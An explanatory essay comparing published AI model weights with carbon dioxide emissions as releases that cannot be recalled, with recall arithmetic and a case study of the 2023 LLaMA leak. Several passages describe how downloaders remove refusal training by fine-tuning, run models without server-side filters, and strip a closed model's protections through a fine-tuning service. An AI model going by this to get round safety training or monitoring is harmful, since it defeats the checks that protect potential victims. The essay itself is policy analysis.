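# Published AI model weights and carbon dioxide: releases that cannot be recalled

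## Model weights, open release and the comparison with carbon dioxide

A trained AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let the public use the model remotely. Others publish the weights as files that anyone can download, a practice called open-weight release. Publication is hard to reverse because every download is a complete working copy, and neither the developer nor a government can find and delete them all.

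A power station can stop burning coal, but its operator has no practical way to recover the carbon dioxide it has already emitted, just as a developer has no practical way to recall published model weights. If the comparison is sound, people deciding whether to publish a model can use some of the reasoning that applies to long-lived pollution, but that reasoning will mislead them if the similarity is superficial.

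### What weights are and what it takes to run them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research written with guidance from over 100 experts, defines weights as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text or other data and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished weights are an ordinary computer file that costs almost nothing to copy.

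The Chinese company Moonshot AI published one of the largest such files, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November 2026. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). Either version fits on a hard disk sold for home use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the model 93 days behind the best proprietary systems at the start of December.

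Model weights are enormous grids of numbers that nobody can read line by line, as they could the source code of ordinary software. People can still change a model without understanding its weights by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. This alters the model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original training cost and produces a derivative, a new model that its maker can publish in turn.

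"Open-weight" is a more accurate term than "open source" for most public models, because their developers usually withhold the training data and code. Outsiders can use and modify these models but cannot rebuild them from scratch. Many developers also attach licences that forbid certain uses. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that such terms restrain determined users, and cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta models whose licence explicitly prohibited this.

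Model weights are "inert" without the means to run them, as *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) puts it, and for large models the means are expensive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates the hardware needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Loading it at one byte per weight takes at least eight Nvidia H100s, specialised data-centre chips for AI that cost roughly $25,000 each. Using full precision and the longest inputs raises the number to twelve, which cost about $300,000, excluding servers and electricity. A much smaller model, with 8 billion weights, which the Chinese company DeepSeek derived from one of its large models, runs on a personal computer.

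Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot made K3.1 Pro, needs far more. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator cards. In *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, the technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026) put their price at over 17 million yuan and their power draw at nearly 45 kilowatts. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks at each step, but an operator must keep them all in fast memory because any of them may be needed next.

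These costs reduce the number of people who can use a frontier model privately, although someone without the hardware can rent it by the hour from a cloud company. They have much less effect on how many people can keep a copy.

### What a host keeps and a publisher gives up

The alternative to publication is hosted access, in which people use the model on its developer's servers, through an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay private. Both arrangements vary in how much access they give, since some hosts let customers fine-tune a model remotely and some publishers release training data and code with the weights. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, nonetheless places the critical boundary where the weights become public, because the developer's relationship to the model changes most there.

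Kimi K3.1 Pro became impossible to recall within about two weeks of its launch. In late October 2026, Moonshot announced on its Kimi website that the model was available immediately through its apps and programming interface, and that the full weights would follow by 4 November. Until it published the weights, Moonshot could have withdrawn the model by switching off its own service. After that, anyone with a copy of the weights could keep running the model even if Moonshot switched off the service.

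Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list the controls a host has over a model and argue that a developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy, for mostly mechanical reasons.

| Lever | Under hosted access | For a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Every request passes through the developer's servers, where staff and software can look for abuse | Requests run on someone else's machine, out of the developer's sight |
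| Limiting or suspending users | The developer can slow down an account or close it | The user needs no account |
| Patching | One update reaches all users at once | The old file goes on working, and each holder decides whether to fetch a new one |
| Investigating abuse | Logs connect an incident to a customer | The developer has no logs and may never hear of the incident |
| Shutting down | The developer turns the model off | The copy runs as before |

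Anyone who downloads a model's weights can get around the safeguards meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. Filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs on the host's servers, so the downloader does not have to run them. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. This training is part of the weights, so the download includes it, but the downloader can remove it by fine-tuning the model, and nobody else is in a position to notice.

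Hosted models are vulnerable too. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through its developer's own fine-tuning service. Unlike a developer that has published its weights, a host can detect such an attempt and cut the customer off.

### Irreversibility and the other properties of open models

Bengio and colleagues state that open-weight releases are irreversible, because once the weights are available for public download, there is no way to roll back all existing copies. They add that platforms such as Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, can take a model down. This is a real obstacle for casual users, but motivated people can still get the model from someone who stored it or uploaded it elsewhere.

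Hardly anyone in the debate disputes that releasing model weights is irreversible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which opposes publishing models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, says so. Even people with a stake in openness agree. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) jointly for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models. They call releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source web software Drupal and a firm supporter of open weights, concedes in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that irreversibility is the strongest argument for restricting a release.

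*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones, including irreversibility, and many later writers have adopted its account. Open models give broader access, since even a developer who wants to restrict downloads to certain people finds the restriction hard to enforce. Users can customise them more, through fine-tuning, compression and other changes that a host would limit or forbid. They can also adapt and run the models locally, without sending data to the developer. The developer cannot rescind access, because it can ask distribution channels to stop supplying the file, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on. Finally, the developer cannot monitor or moderate use.

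Kapoor and colleagues qualify the last point. People can run an open model on their own machines, on general-purpose rented computers, or through companies that specialise in hosting models. These hosting companies know which models their customers use, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. The largest models need a rack of expensive hardware, so much of their use probably goes through such companies. But a user who wants to avoid scrutiny would choose one of the other routes.

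The same properties produce the benefits. Outside researchers can examine an open model directly, check its developer's claims and do safety research that hosted access does not permit, although some questions also require the training data. They can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, whereas companies regularly retire the models they host. Hospitals and banks can keep sensitive records on their own premises. Bengio and colleagues mention versions for minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking, which small organisations could not afford to build from scratch. Tse and colleagues add that defenders against cyberattacks can adapt and run open models on their own systems, and that publication spreads influence over AI beyond a few rich companies and countries. According to Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), only an open model can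 truly belong to its user, rather than being something a company lets people use on its terms.

### The comparison stated as an argument

Writers on open weights have reached for various images of the missing way back. Özcan and colleagues speak of having "no undo button". The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, long an advocate of free software, compared a published model to a bomb given away free that nobody necessarily knows how to defuse, in an interview that formed the basis of Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*. The comparison with carbon dioxide is less dramatic and makes a more definite claim. In its shortest form it runs:

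1. Nobody can practically call back carbon dioxide after emitting it.
2. Nobody can call back the weights of a model after publishing them.
3. So publishing weights deserves the caution that people owe to irreversible emissions.

Both premises are roughly true, but the conclusion does not follow from them alone, because many things that cannot be recalled, such as a published cake recipe, do no harm. The argument depends on many further assumptions about carbon dioxide, weights and the other choices that AI developers face.

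Published model weights and carbon dioxide persist differently, although the comparison assumes they persist alike. Much of the carbon dioxide from a chimney will affect the climate for centuries without anyone maintaining it. Model weights last only while someone keeps a copy, and they are useful only while someone has a machine that can run them. Unlike the gas, however, weights can multiply, and one upload can become thousands of copies within days.

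A single tonne of carbon dioxide makes no detectable difference, and the damage comes from the accumulated total. A model release looks more like a single large event, which is perhaps why Lessig thought of a bomb, but Bengio and colleagues warn that the risk from releases can also accumulate. Each release in a series can add an acceptably small marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose, and the total can still rise substantially.

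The assumption that persistence means lasting harm is more doubtful. Carbon dioxide warms the planet for as long as it stays in the air, whatever anyone intends. Model weights harm nobody until someone with the hardware and the motive uses them against a target that is still vulnerable. A model that cannot be recalled could therefore become harmless as defences improve. But if it had already enabled a theft or a death, recalling it would not undo the harm. The evidence so far is thin. Buytaert wrote in July 2026 that he had seen no public sign of an open-weight model making mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier, but that he thought it was only a matter of time.

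Carbon dioxide is a waste product of burning coal for heat, but people who publish weights want the copies to last, because a researcher or a hospital can rely on a model that nobody can withdraw. A rule that treated every surviving copy as pollution would therefore count much of the benefit of publishing as damage.

Finally, the argument singles out publication, so it depends on other decisions about AI being easier to undo. Hosted access can also have lasting effects. The host can turn the model off, but that does not retrieve the malicious code a customer obtained from it last month, or restore the jobs and habits that changed while it was running. Keeping weights private does not guarantee that they stay private either. Bengio and colleagues point out that thieves or insiders could release them. Weights released this way would be just as impossible to recall, and the developer would have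 no control over the timing.

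## How carbon dioxide and copied files persist, and what removing them would take

Calling an emission or a release irreversible can mean that nobody can recall it, that nobody can regain control over what it does, or that nobody can repair the harm it causes. Often only some of these are true. A car maker can recall cars with faulty brakes, but that doesn't heal anyone already hurt in a crash. A town can repair its flood damage while the carbon dioxide that helped raise the sea stays in the air.

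### Recall, control and repair

Environmental scientists often call a change "irreversible" without defining the word. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) examined 91 articles that made substantial use of irreversibility or its opposite, and found that only about a quarter gave a definition. Some researchers meant that a change was permanent, as extinction is, while others meant that it would outlast some period that matters to people. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses the second sense. Its glossary defines a change as irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that. A climate scientist can therefore call a change irreversible and still believe that people could undo it with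 enough machinery. People who call the release of model weights irreversible usually mean that deliberate efforts to undo it would fail.

Irreversibility is too common to be an objection by itself. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that time runs only one way, so every loss is irreversible in a sense, even an afternoon spent playing tennis instead of working. Sunstein thinks environmentalists usually have one of two narrower worries. They may want to keep their options open while they learn more, which Sunstein considers the best fit for climate change. Or they may fear losing something, such as a species, that differs in quality from anything people could get in exchange. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks whether calling a change irreversible in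 each sense only describes it or also evaluates it.

The most useful tool for comparing carbon dioxide with copied files comes from Verbruggen's *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (2013). Verbruggen treats reversibility as a matter of degree and measures how revocable an action is by the cost of revoking it, which changes over time. Reversibility also depends on whether people want the identical thing back or would accept something that does the same job.

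An emitter can recall carbon dioxide by paying someone to remove an equal amount from the air anywhere on Earth. It need not recover the same molecules, because each one warms the planet as much as any other. The removal may be ruinously expensive, but it can be bought, and its price grows roughly in line with the number of tonnes. Revoking a release of model weights takes almost no effort until the first outsider downloads the file, and then it gets harder as fast as the copies spread. Every copy has to be deleted, since deleting one in Oslo does nothing about another in Lima.

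A power station loses control of its exhaust once it leaves the chimney, just as a developer loses control of a model once someone downloads it. Governments could in principle counteract some of the warming by cooling the planet in other ways. Others can regain some control over a model without recalling it, because it needs a computer to run. Companies that rent out large machines could refuse to run it, though this would not stop anyone who owns suitable hardware.

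Even a perfect recall would not repair harm already done, such as the extinction of a species because of carbon dioxide emissions or the death of someone killed with a model's help. Harm can also be repaired without a recall. If thieves exploit a flaw found with an open model in a widely used program, the program's maker can fix the flaw and insurers can compensate the victims, even if no copy of the model is deleted.

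### How long carbon dioxide lasts

Natural processes move carbon dioxide from the air into the ocean, plants and soil, quickly at first and then very slowly, rather than destroying it as they do methane. Joos, Roth and colleagues (2013), in *Carbon dioxide and climate impulse response functions*, measured the pace by running the same experiment in fifteen climate models. They held the concentration in the air at its 2010 level of 389 parts per million, added a sudden pulse containing 100 billion tonnes of carbon, and tracked how much of it remained in the air over the following centuries. The pulse equals about 367 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or eight and a half years of emissions at the 2026 rate.

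They then fitted a formula to the average of the models. The share of the pulse still in the air after *t* years is

share(*t*) = 0.2173 + 0.2240 e^(−*t*/394.4) + 0.2824 e^(−*t*/36.54) + 0.2763 e^(−*t*/4.304)

Each exponential term is a portion of the pulse that fades at its own speed, with the number under *t* giving the time in years for that portion to shrink to about 37% of its starting size. The constant at the front is a portion that does not fade at all within the formula's range of 1,000 years. Putting in a few dates gives:

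| Years after the pulse | Constant | Slow term | Middle term | Fast term | Share still in the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.217 | 0.224 | 0.282 | 0.276 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.217 | 0.213 | 0.163 | 0.003 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.217 | 0.174 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.217 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 23.5% |

In the first 20 years, 40% of the carbon dioxide pulse leaves the air, but only about another 36% of the original pulse leaves over the next 980 years. On average, the models show 25% still in the air after 1,000 years, give or take 9 percentage points, with 59% in the ocean and the rest on land. Methane, by contrast, has a lifetime of about 12 years, so almost all of a methane pulse would be gone within a century.

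The four terms are a convenient fit and do not correspond to four physical processes. Reactions with rock and ocean sediment eventually remove even the share represented by the constant, over periods from many thousands of years to hundreds of thousands. The result also depends on later emissions, because a warmer ocean that already holds more carbon absorbs less. When Joos and colleagues ran one of the models with very high future emissions, well over 80% of the pulse was still in the air after 1,000 years.

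Warming lasts even longer than these shares suggest. In *Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions*, Solomon, Plattner and colleagues (2009) used a climate model to raise the carbon dioxide concentration to peaks from 450 to 1,200 parts per million and then cut emissions to zero at once. The concentration fell in every case, but until the year 3000 the temperature stayed within about half a degree of its level when emissions stopped. The temperature changes little because two effects nearly cancel. As carbon dioxide leaves the air, it traps less heat, but the ocean, which had delayed some of the warming by absorbing heat, absorbs less as it warms. Both effects depend on how fast deep water mixes with surface water, so they proceed at a similar pace.

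Some consequences keep growing after the temperature levels off. Seawater expands as heat moves deeper, and Solomon and colleagues calculated that this expansion alone would eventually raise the sea by at least 0.4 to 1 metre if the carbon dioxide concentration passed 600 parts per million this century. Melting ice would add to that. They also expected a peak of about 450 parts per million to reduce dry-season rain by roughly 8 to 10% in southern Europe, northern Africa and western Australia. That loss would be similar to the American "dust bowl" drought of the 1930s, but would last for centuries instead of a decade or two.

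Solomon and colleagues defined "irreversible" as lasting beyond the year 3000 and excluded any technology that might remove carbon dioxide or cool the planet. Their result describes what happens if people stop emitting and then do nothing else, so it leaves open whether people could remove the gas.

Past warming is irreversible for at least 1,000 years, but future warming still depends on how much and how quickly people cut emissions. Some people have wrongly concluded from the irreversibility of past warming that nothing they do now will make a difference. Matthews and Solomon (2013), in *Irreversible Does Not Mean Unavoidable*, trace part of this mistake to the phrase "warming in the pipeline", which refers to the extra warming that would follow if the concentration of carbon dioxide stayed fixed at its current level. The ocean and land constantly absorb carbon dioxide, so the concentration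 can stay fixed only if people keep emitting. If emissions stopped, the concentration would fall and the temperature would hold roughly steady, as in the experiment with zero emissions.

That reasoning applies quite well to model weights. Nobody can recall the models that companies have already published, but this does not oblige any company to publish its next one. Anyone who argues that further releases are inevitable because many weights are already public needs another reason, such as a competitor about to publish an equally capable model.

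### What removing the gas would take

People already remove 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, about 5% of what they emit, and new and restored forests account for nearly all of it (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, 2026). Newer methods include filtering carbon dioxide directly out of the air, spreading crushed rock that reacts with it, and turning plant waste into biochar, a form of charcoal that keeps its carbon for a long time. Together they remove about 2 million tonnes a year. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects total emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for the year, and at that rate the world emits 2 million tonnes in about 25 minutes.

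Removing carbon dioxide costs from less than $10 to more than $1,000 a tonne. For most methods the upper estimates exceed $200, well above what polluters currently pay to emit a tonne. Edwards and colleagues warn that estimates vary widely even for a single method, partly because researchers disagree about which costs to include, such as the cost of checking that the carbon stays stored.

The air holds nearly 1,170 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide than it did in 1750. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (2026) gives a concentration of 427.7 parts per million for 2026, against about 278 in 1750, an excess of roughly 150 parts per million. Joos and colleagues use a conversion of 2.123 billion tonnes of carbon for each part per million, and a tonne of carbon makes 44/12 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Removing the excess at today's rate would take more than 500 years, even with no new emissions, and at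 $200 a tonne it would cost over $230 trillion. Both figures are too low because, as the concentration in the air fell, the ocean would release some of the carbon it has absorbed.

The newer methods are growing by about 40% a year. At that rate, they would take about 18 years to reach a billion tonnes a year, still a small fraction of current emissions. However, *Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the same assessment, found that actual increases in recent years had reached only 20% of projected capacity. A bioethanol plant in Illinois normally buries 0.43 million tonnes a year, equal to about a fifth of what the newer methods removed in 2025. It stopped injecting in October 2024 after its operators detected fluid moving in the underground reservoir, and did not resume until September 2025.

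Removing small amounts of carbon dioxide from the air is possible, but removing the whole excess is far from feasible. A family could pay to cancel ten tonnes of emissions today, for anything from under $100 to over $10,000. Cancelling the emissions of a power station that emits four million tonnes a year would take twice as much removal as the newer methods now achieve worldwide. The obstacles are money, land, energy and time, and each gets smaller if emissions fall or removal gets cheaper.

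### Why one surviving copy is enough

Deleting a file takes almost no effort, but published weights are hard to recall because deleting one copy leaves the others intact. By contrast, moving a tonne of carbon dioxide underground leaves a tonne less in the air. Copying a file writes the same numbers somewhere else and leaves the original unchanged, so even a copy of a copy is as good as the original. Recipients can confirm this with a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that almost certainly changes if even one of its numbers does.

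A single surviving copy can restore the whole supply. If its owner gives a copy to one new person a day, and every recipient does the same, there are 1,024 copies after ten days. Large files slow the copying but do not prevent it. The compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 1.4 terabytes, which takes a little over three hours to send at one gigabit per second, a speed available to many homes.

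A worked example shows how demanding a complete recall would be. Suppose that 1,000 people hold copies of a model and that each of them deletes it with probability 0.99, independently of the others. That would be a remarkably successful campaign. The expected number of surviving copies is 1,000 × 0.01, which is ten. The chance that none survives is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.004%, roughly one in 23,000. Better compliance helps, but it has to be extraordinarily good:

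| Chance that each holder deletes the file | Expected surviving copies | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

To have a 95% chance of removing every copy from 1,000 holders, the campaign would need to keep its chance of failing with each holder to about 1 in 19,500 or lower. With 10,000 holders, that chance would have to be about 1 in 195,000 or lower.

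These calculations assume that holders decide independently, which is unrealistic. Suppose a single company holds all 1,000 copies and will either delete them all, with a 99% chance, or keep them all. The expected number of survivors is still ten, but the chance of a complete recall rises to 99%. If ten such companies hold 100 copies each and decide independently, it is about 90%. Recall is plausible when a few organisations hold every copy, which is one reason why sharing weights with a few trusted partners is very different from publishing them.

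Publication creates the opposite problem. Suppose 990 holders are certain to delete the file and ten are certain to keep it. The average chance of deletion is still 99%, and ten copies still survive, but a complete recall is now impossible. More generally, if holders decide independently and the average stays the same, the chance of complete recall is greatest when everyone is equally likely to comply. The 0.004% estimate is therefore optimistic for a published model, because people respond very differently to requests from a company or a court, and those who want the model for a crime have the most reason to ignore them.

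The example is also optimistic in assuming that the number of copies stays at 1,000. News of a recall gives people a reason to save the file while they can, so the attempt may create new copies as well as remove old ones.

Copies of a model disappear when disks fail or people delete old models to make room for new ones. A model that nobody cared about could vanish this way without any recall. But while the ocean's uptake gradually reduces the carbon dioxide in the air, a model remains fully available until its last usable copy is gone. People are most likely to keep copying the models they find most useful.

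A government that had found and deleted 999 copies of a model's weights could not tell whether any remained, because no instrument counts the copies of a file and a disk in a drawer gives off no signal. By contrast, scientists know the average concentration of carbon dioxide in 2025 to within about 0.1 parts per million, so they can check whether removal is working.

### What a partial removal achieves

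Removing half the excess carbon dioxide would lower its concentration from 427.7 to about 353 parts per million and reduce the extra heat it traps by roughly 45%, calculated with the formula in Joos and colleagues. The reduction is not exactly half because the heat trapped rises with the logarithm of the concentration. Smaller removals would bring smaller benefits roughly in proportion, so a removal programme that ran out of money halfway would still have done some good.

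Deleting half the copies of a model may do almost nothing to reduce the risk of misuse. If 500 of 1,000 copies remain and some are easy to find, anyone who wants the model can still get it. A recall may even take the model mainly from people who were doing no harm with it, since a hospital is more likely to comply than a criminal is.

Calling a recall all-or-nothing is a slight exaggeration, though. People can use a model only if they can find a working copy, and the number of copies affects how hard that is only indirectly. If the last ten copies were on private disks whose owners never shared them, most people could not get the model, even though the recall had technically failed. But any one of the ten owners could make it available again with a single upload. Carbon dioxide removal can also fail, but the amount released is limited by the amount removed. When a planted forest burns, it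 releases no more carbon than it had stored.

Harm also builds up differently for carbon dioxide and copied AI models. In the climate models that Joos and colleagues ran, a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon warmed the planet by about 0.2 degrees within 20 years, and a second pulse of the same size would add roughly as much again. A second copy of an AI model has the same capabilities as the first but gives another person access, which matters a lot when only a few people have the model and hardly at all once anyone can download it. Risk may still add up across releases of different models.

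Carbon dioxide warms the planet without anyone using it, whereas a model does harm only if someone loads it onto a suitable machine, asks it for something harmful and acts on the answer. Each of those steps is a chance to intervene. Officials who cannot recall a file can still monitor who rents the hardware that the largest models need, or help likely victims protect themselves. But these measures have to keep working for as long as somebody has a copy and the targets remain vulnerable, while securely buried carbon dioxide only has to be checked for leaks.

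## The LLaMA leak of 2023

In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta had been sharing with selected researchers. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's private AI model had leaked to the public. Meta noticed within days and tried to have the copies removed, so the leak is an example of an actual attempt at recall.

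### How the weights got out

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It offered access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories, under a noncommercial licence. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) gives the prevention of misuse as one reason for these limits. People applied through an online form, and Meta emailed those it approved a personal download link, which they pasted into a script from Meta's *LLaMA* page on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each then had a complete copy, and little besides the licence and their own good faith stopped them from passing it on.

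The package contained four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, they take up about 235 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external disk. Meta reported that the 13-billion model beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on many standard tests. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* pointed out that the 13-billion model could run on one data-centre chip that anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour.

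About a week after the announcement, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent of the files. People who download a torrent also send pieces of it to each other, so there is no central server to shut down. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates the post to the evening of Thursday 2 March, Indian time, while The Verge gives 3 March. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who had both the leaked files and Meta's official ones, compared them for The Verge and found that they matched.

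On 3 March, somebody proposed on Meta's GitHub page that the company save bandwidth by adding the torrent link to its download instructions. A second proposal the next day pointed to copies on Hugging Face.

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, began downloading the torrent and found the leaker's personal download link among the files, apparently left by accident. The link still worked and downloaded the weights from Meta's servers much faster than the torrent did. Presser shared it with a script, llama-dl, that downloaded all four models in 98 minutes. Meta shut the link off within about two hours, so anyone who had started promptly could have finished in time.

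In an interview transcript that Presser posted online as shawwn (2023), Presser describes spending 90 minutes copying everything to a storage service that charges nothing for downloads after Meta closed the link. Presser then changed the script to use the new copy, announced it on Twitter, and assumed that thousands of people downloaded LLaMA as a result. Closing the link was the only step that Meta could take entirely on its own servers. It cut off the fast route to the weights for about two hours, during which the torrent kept working.

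### Models with few safeguards to remove

The LLaMA models were base models, which means Meta had trained them to continue a piece of text but not to answer questions or refuse harmful requests as a chatbot does. Meta's *LLaMA Model Card* warned that they had "not been trained with human feedback" and could produce toxic, offensive or false text. The only mitigation it listed was a filter on the training data, which selected web pages by how closely they resembled Wikipedia and the pages Wikipedia cites. Meta's other protections were the application form and the licence, which did little to stop anyone who downloaded the models by torrent from misusing them.

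A fraudster therefore had no refusals to overcome, but the missing training also made LLaMA awkward to use. Presser explained that a user could not just ask what the theory of relativity was. Typing "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" and letting the model finish the sentence worked better.

The default settings in Meta's sample code produced rambling, repetitive text, so for several days many people on Twitter thought LLaMA was bad. Presser then adjusted the settings, adding a penalty for repetition, and got results that seemed close to GPT-3. Anyone who had the files could make the same change, so the leaked model became more useful within days although its weights stayed the same.

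### What the takedowns reached

On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to remove the copies advertised in the second GitHub proposal, and Hugging Face complied. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, posted the text of a takedown notice and warned users not to upload the weights, as Vice reported.

Two weeks later, on 20 March, a contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl. Meta (2023) stated in the notice that all or most of the repository's forks, or copies made by other GitHub users, infringed its rights to the same extent as the original. Because there were more than 100 forks, GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

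llama-dl was a short script that told a computer where to find the weights. The weights were in Presser's online storage and on the disks of everyone who had downloaded them, and Meta's notice to GitHub did not cover those copies. GitHub restored the removed material after the affected user filed a counter-notice arguing that it did not qualify for copyright protection. In early 2024, Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, relaying a Business Insider report, said that Meta appeared to have taken no further legal action.

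The takedowns made LLaMA somewhat harder to find on the sites where developers usually look, but mostly for cautious people. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, said much the same about the leak itself in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. He said Meta had tried to strike a balance and had ended up with a model that was still relatively closed to the general public but open to every malicious person who looked for it.

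A copy of the smallest LLaMA model, *llama-7b*, is still on Hugging Face, uploaded by a user called huggyllama. A note on the page tells visitors to use it only if Meta has granted them access and they have lost their copy or had trouble converting it. The page showed 193,615 monthly downloads in early 2025 and 189,033 in mid-2026. Automated software that fetches the same file repeatedly can inflate these figures, so the number of people downloading the model may be much lower, but it is still in active circulation more than three years after the leak, although far better models are free.

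### The first tools and derivatives

People were already adapting LLaMA while Meta was still sending notices. On 8 March, Stella Biderman, the director of the AI research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing power would be the main constraint, since most people did not own the hardware to run the largest version. Two days later, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running the models on a laptop. He had written it in an evening and was not sure it worked.

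The program stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which loses some precision but shrinks the smallest model from about 13 gigabytes to 4. The software developer Simon Willison had it running on a MacBook by 11 March. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) compared the episode to the open release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, which led to a rush of new tools because developers could take the model apart and change it.

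LLaMA's biggest remaining weakness, in Willison's view, was that it had never learned to follow instructions. Researchers at Stanford University supplied a remedy on 13 March with Alpaca, a derivative of the smallest model. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, describe a recipe with two steps:

1. They started from 175 instructions with answers, all written by people, and had an OpenAI model generate 52,000 more in the same style. This cost less than $500.
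2. They fine-tuned LLaMA on these examples for three hours on eight data-centre chips, which cost less than $100.

Five of the students on the team then compared Alpaca's answers with those of the OpenAI model, without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and the OpenAI model won 89. The team acknowledged the limits of this small test and added that Alpaca seemed to make up facts more often than the OpenAI model. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the Stanford researchers, attributed much of Alpaca's performance to Meta's LLaMA in The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

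Taori and colleagues at Stanford published Alpaca's data and recipe but held back the weights while they asked Meta for guidance. They also ran a public demonstration with a content filter, but soon took it down, citing hosting costs and the filter's inadequacies. They could do this because they hosted the demonstration, but they could not take down Alpaca-LoRA, a re-creation that another developer had put online and that ran on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer the size of a credit card. They had foreseen such re-creations, and reasoned that the recipe was so simple that releasing the weights as well would add little risk.

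On 30 March another group released Vicuna, made by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter model on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. The Vicuna Team (2023) put the training cost at around $300 and made the weights available for noncommercial use. It used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to judge Vicuna's quality, which it estimated at more than 90% of ChatGPT's. It called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

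The leak was only partly responsible for these developments. Researchers with Meta's permission could have produced Alpaca and Vicuna without it, and llama.cpp contains no weights. But the leak greatly increased the number of people who could use these tools. Without it, llama.cpp would have been useful only to the researchers on Meta's list.

### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a US Senate subcommittee on technology and law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (US Senate, 2023). They accepted that open models help researchers find flaws and that they keep a few companies from dominating AI. But they accused Meta of releasing LLaMA with little apparent forethought, and argued that the company should have known the model would spread. They wrote that LLaMA, unlike a hosted model, would "always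 be available to bad actors".

To illustrate the lack of safeguards, the senators cited a request for a note from someone pretending to be the recipient's son and asking for money. ChatGPT refused to write it, but LLaMA complied. The senators asked Meta to tell them by 15 June how many researchers it had approved, what it had done to prevent a leak, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own servers instead. Neither Meta nor the senators appear to have published any reply.

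On 18 July, six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 and dropped the restriction to researchers. It offered the weights to "individuals, creators, researchers and businesses of all sizes" on its *Llama 2* page, in versions of up to 70 billion weights, and the licence allowed most commercial use. The release included chat models with safety training, which, unlike the first LLaMA, had refusals that users could remove.

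Meta may well have thought the leak had been harmless, but it also had business reasons for doing this. The senators had noted in June that Meta's chief AI scientist had said open models were key to the company's commercial success.

### Predicted and documented harm

Several people made predictions in the first days of the leak that are specific enough to compare with later events.

| Prediction in March 2023 | What followed |
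|---|---|
| "Loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" (the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish, in The Verge) | No well-documented wave that investigators traced to LLaMA |
| Disinformation, malware and instructions for explosives (CyberScoop) | No well-documented case that depended on the leaked weights |
| Less trust between companies and researchers, making models harder to release (Biderman, in The Verge) | Meta published its next model to everyone within five months |
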